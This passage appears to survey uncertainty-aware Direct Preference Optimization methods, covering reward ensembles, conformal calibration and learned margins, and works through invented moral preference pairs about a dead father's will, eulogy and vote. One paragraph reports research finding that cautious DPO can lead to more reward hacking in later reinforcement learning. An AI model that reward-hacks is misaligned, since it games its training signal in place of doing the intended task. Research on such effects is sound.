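In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several language models instead of several reward models. They divide the preference data into separate parts and train a LoRA adapter on each with DPO, adding a positive constant inside the sigmoid. In their theory, the constant shrinks as votes accumulate, from 1.10 for an answer that won 3 of 4 votes to 0.08 for one that won 75 of 100. In their experiments, the constant's value made little difference.

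To answer a prompt, the system takes the lowest probability that any member gives each answer, with a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one. On a standard set of instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat the model it started from in 76.1% of comparisons, while two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation reached 70.7% and 69.7%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got much worse. Using too many members reduced quality because each had less data.

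One version of the method reacts to an unfamiliar prompt as a whole. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probability any member gives that answer. Ignoring the correction, suppose one member approves the change to the will with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The lowest probability is then 0.1 for approving and 0.1 for declining, so the system accepts one answer in five on average. If both members approve with probability 0.9, it accepts every answer. Barla and colleagues suggest answering "I do not know" after too many rejections, but they leave this to future work. The number of rejections would also rise when members make the same choice in different words.

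There is some evidence that disagreement among language models' implicit rewards can track errors. *POETS* (2026) reports a near-perfect correlation between the variance of these rewards and the squared error, but this was on molecule-design benchmarks, where the true score is available.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add conformal calibration to DPO in *LatentCP-DPO*. They train a first language model on part of the labelled data and use another part to measure how reliable its predictions are. They then train a second model against the worst plausible preference for each unlabelled pair. If either answer could plausibly win, the best margin in the worst case is zero, so the second model keeps the original odds between the two answers. If only one could plausibly win, the target margin is finite, and it is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when the settings allow a preference probability as low as 80%.

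Like other conformal guarantees, this one doesn't cover novel moral topics, and it requires the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. The uncertainty comes from a single model's confidence. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO, and the sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller. Liu and colleagues prove that these uncertainty sets can introduce a bias that remains no matter how many unlabelled pairs the developer adds.

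Two other methods learn an adjustment for each prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the difference between implicit rewards by a learned scale. Without the extra margins they use for strong preferences, a scale of 2 halves the initial weight to 0.25, so uncertainty common to both answers no longer cancels. But because the scale represents noise in human feedback, it could reduce learning from contested cases, as a filter on predicted variance could. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) compares each answer's implicit reward with a learned value for the prompt and interprets that value as an uncertainty penalty.

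Cautious training with DPO may not protect a model from reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that a stronger pull towards the original model during DPO can lead to more reward hacking afterwards.

### Three kinds of moral preference pair

None of these studies separates familiar moral pairs from unfamiliar ones, so we have to infer the effect on moral training from the formulas. The table gives the initial gradient weights for four invented pairs, with uncertainties of 0.5 for unfamiliar answers and 0.1 for those the ensemble treats as familiar.

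| Pair | Preferred answer's uncertainty | Rejected answer's uncertainty | Weight, difference penalty | Weight, sum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest words about an abusive father, preferred to a conventional tribute | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Collecting what the dead father wrote, preferred to approving the change to his will | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| The same pair about the will, with both answers unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
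| Declining to cast the father's vote, preferred to casting it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the preferred answer is the unfamiliar one, the penalty makes the language model learn less from the judgement. This is reasonable if the label is likely to be a mistake. But if the developer asked people about the eulogy because nobody had judged such a case, the penalty reduces learning from the information that was missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does the opposite, increasing learning on parts of preferred answers where a model that processes text and images is uncertain about the visual content.

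The developer can avoid some of this by adding the new judgements to the reward ensemble's training data before calculating the uncertainties. But the spread then becomes worse at detecting mistaken labels, because members trained to fit a wrong label will tend to agree with it. In Houliston and colleagues' design, if the five 90% samples were independent, about 59% of the pairs were in all five members' training data. The developer could look for doubtful labels using members that weren't trained on the pair in question, have people check those labels, and then retrain the ensemble to set the penalty.

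When the rejected answer is unfamiliar, the language model learns more quickly to avoid it. The developer probably wants this in the case of the will. But if a judge had preferred the conventional tribute, the same rule would suppress the honest answer more strongly than that single vote justifies.

In the last row of the table, all the members wrongly score the vote as if it were a toast, and the difference penalty has no effect. The language model can still learn the right answer, because the judge's label marks which answer to favour. In distillation, by contrast, if every reward model in the set gives casting the vote a margin of 2, the language model learns to cast it, even if the judge rejected that answer. The penalised loss passes on an error about a labelled pair only if the judges made it too. But if no pair in the data concerns a vote by someone who has died, the loss has no term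 for the case, and the language model will extrapolate from the toasts.
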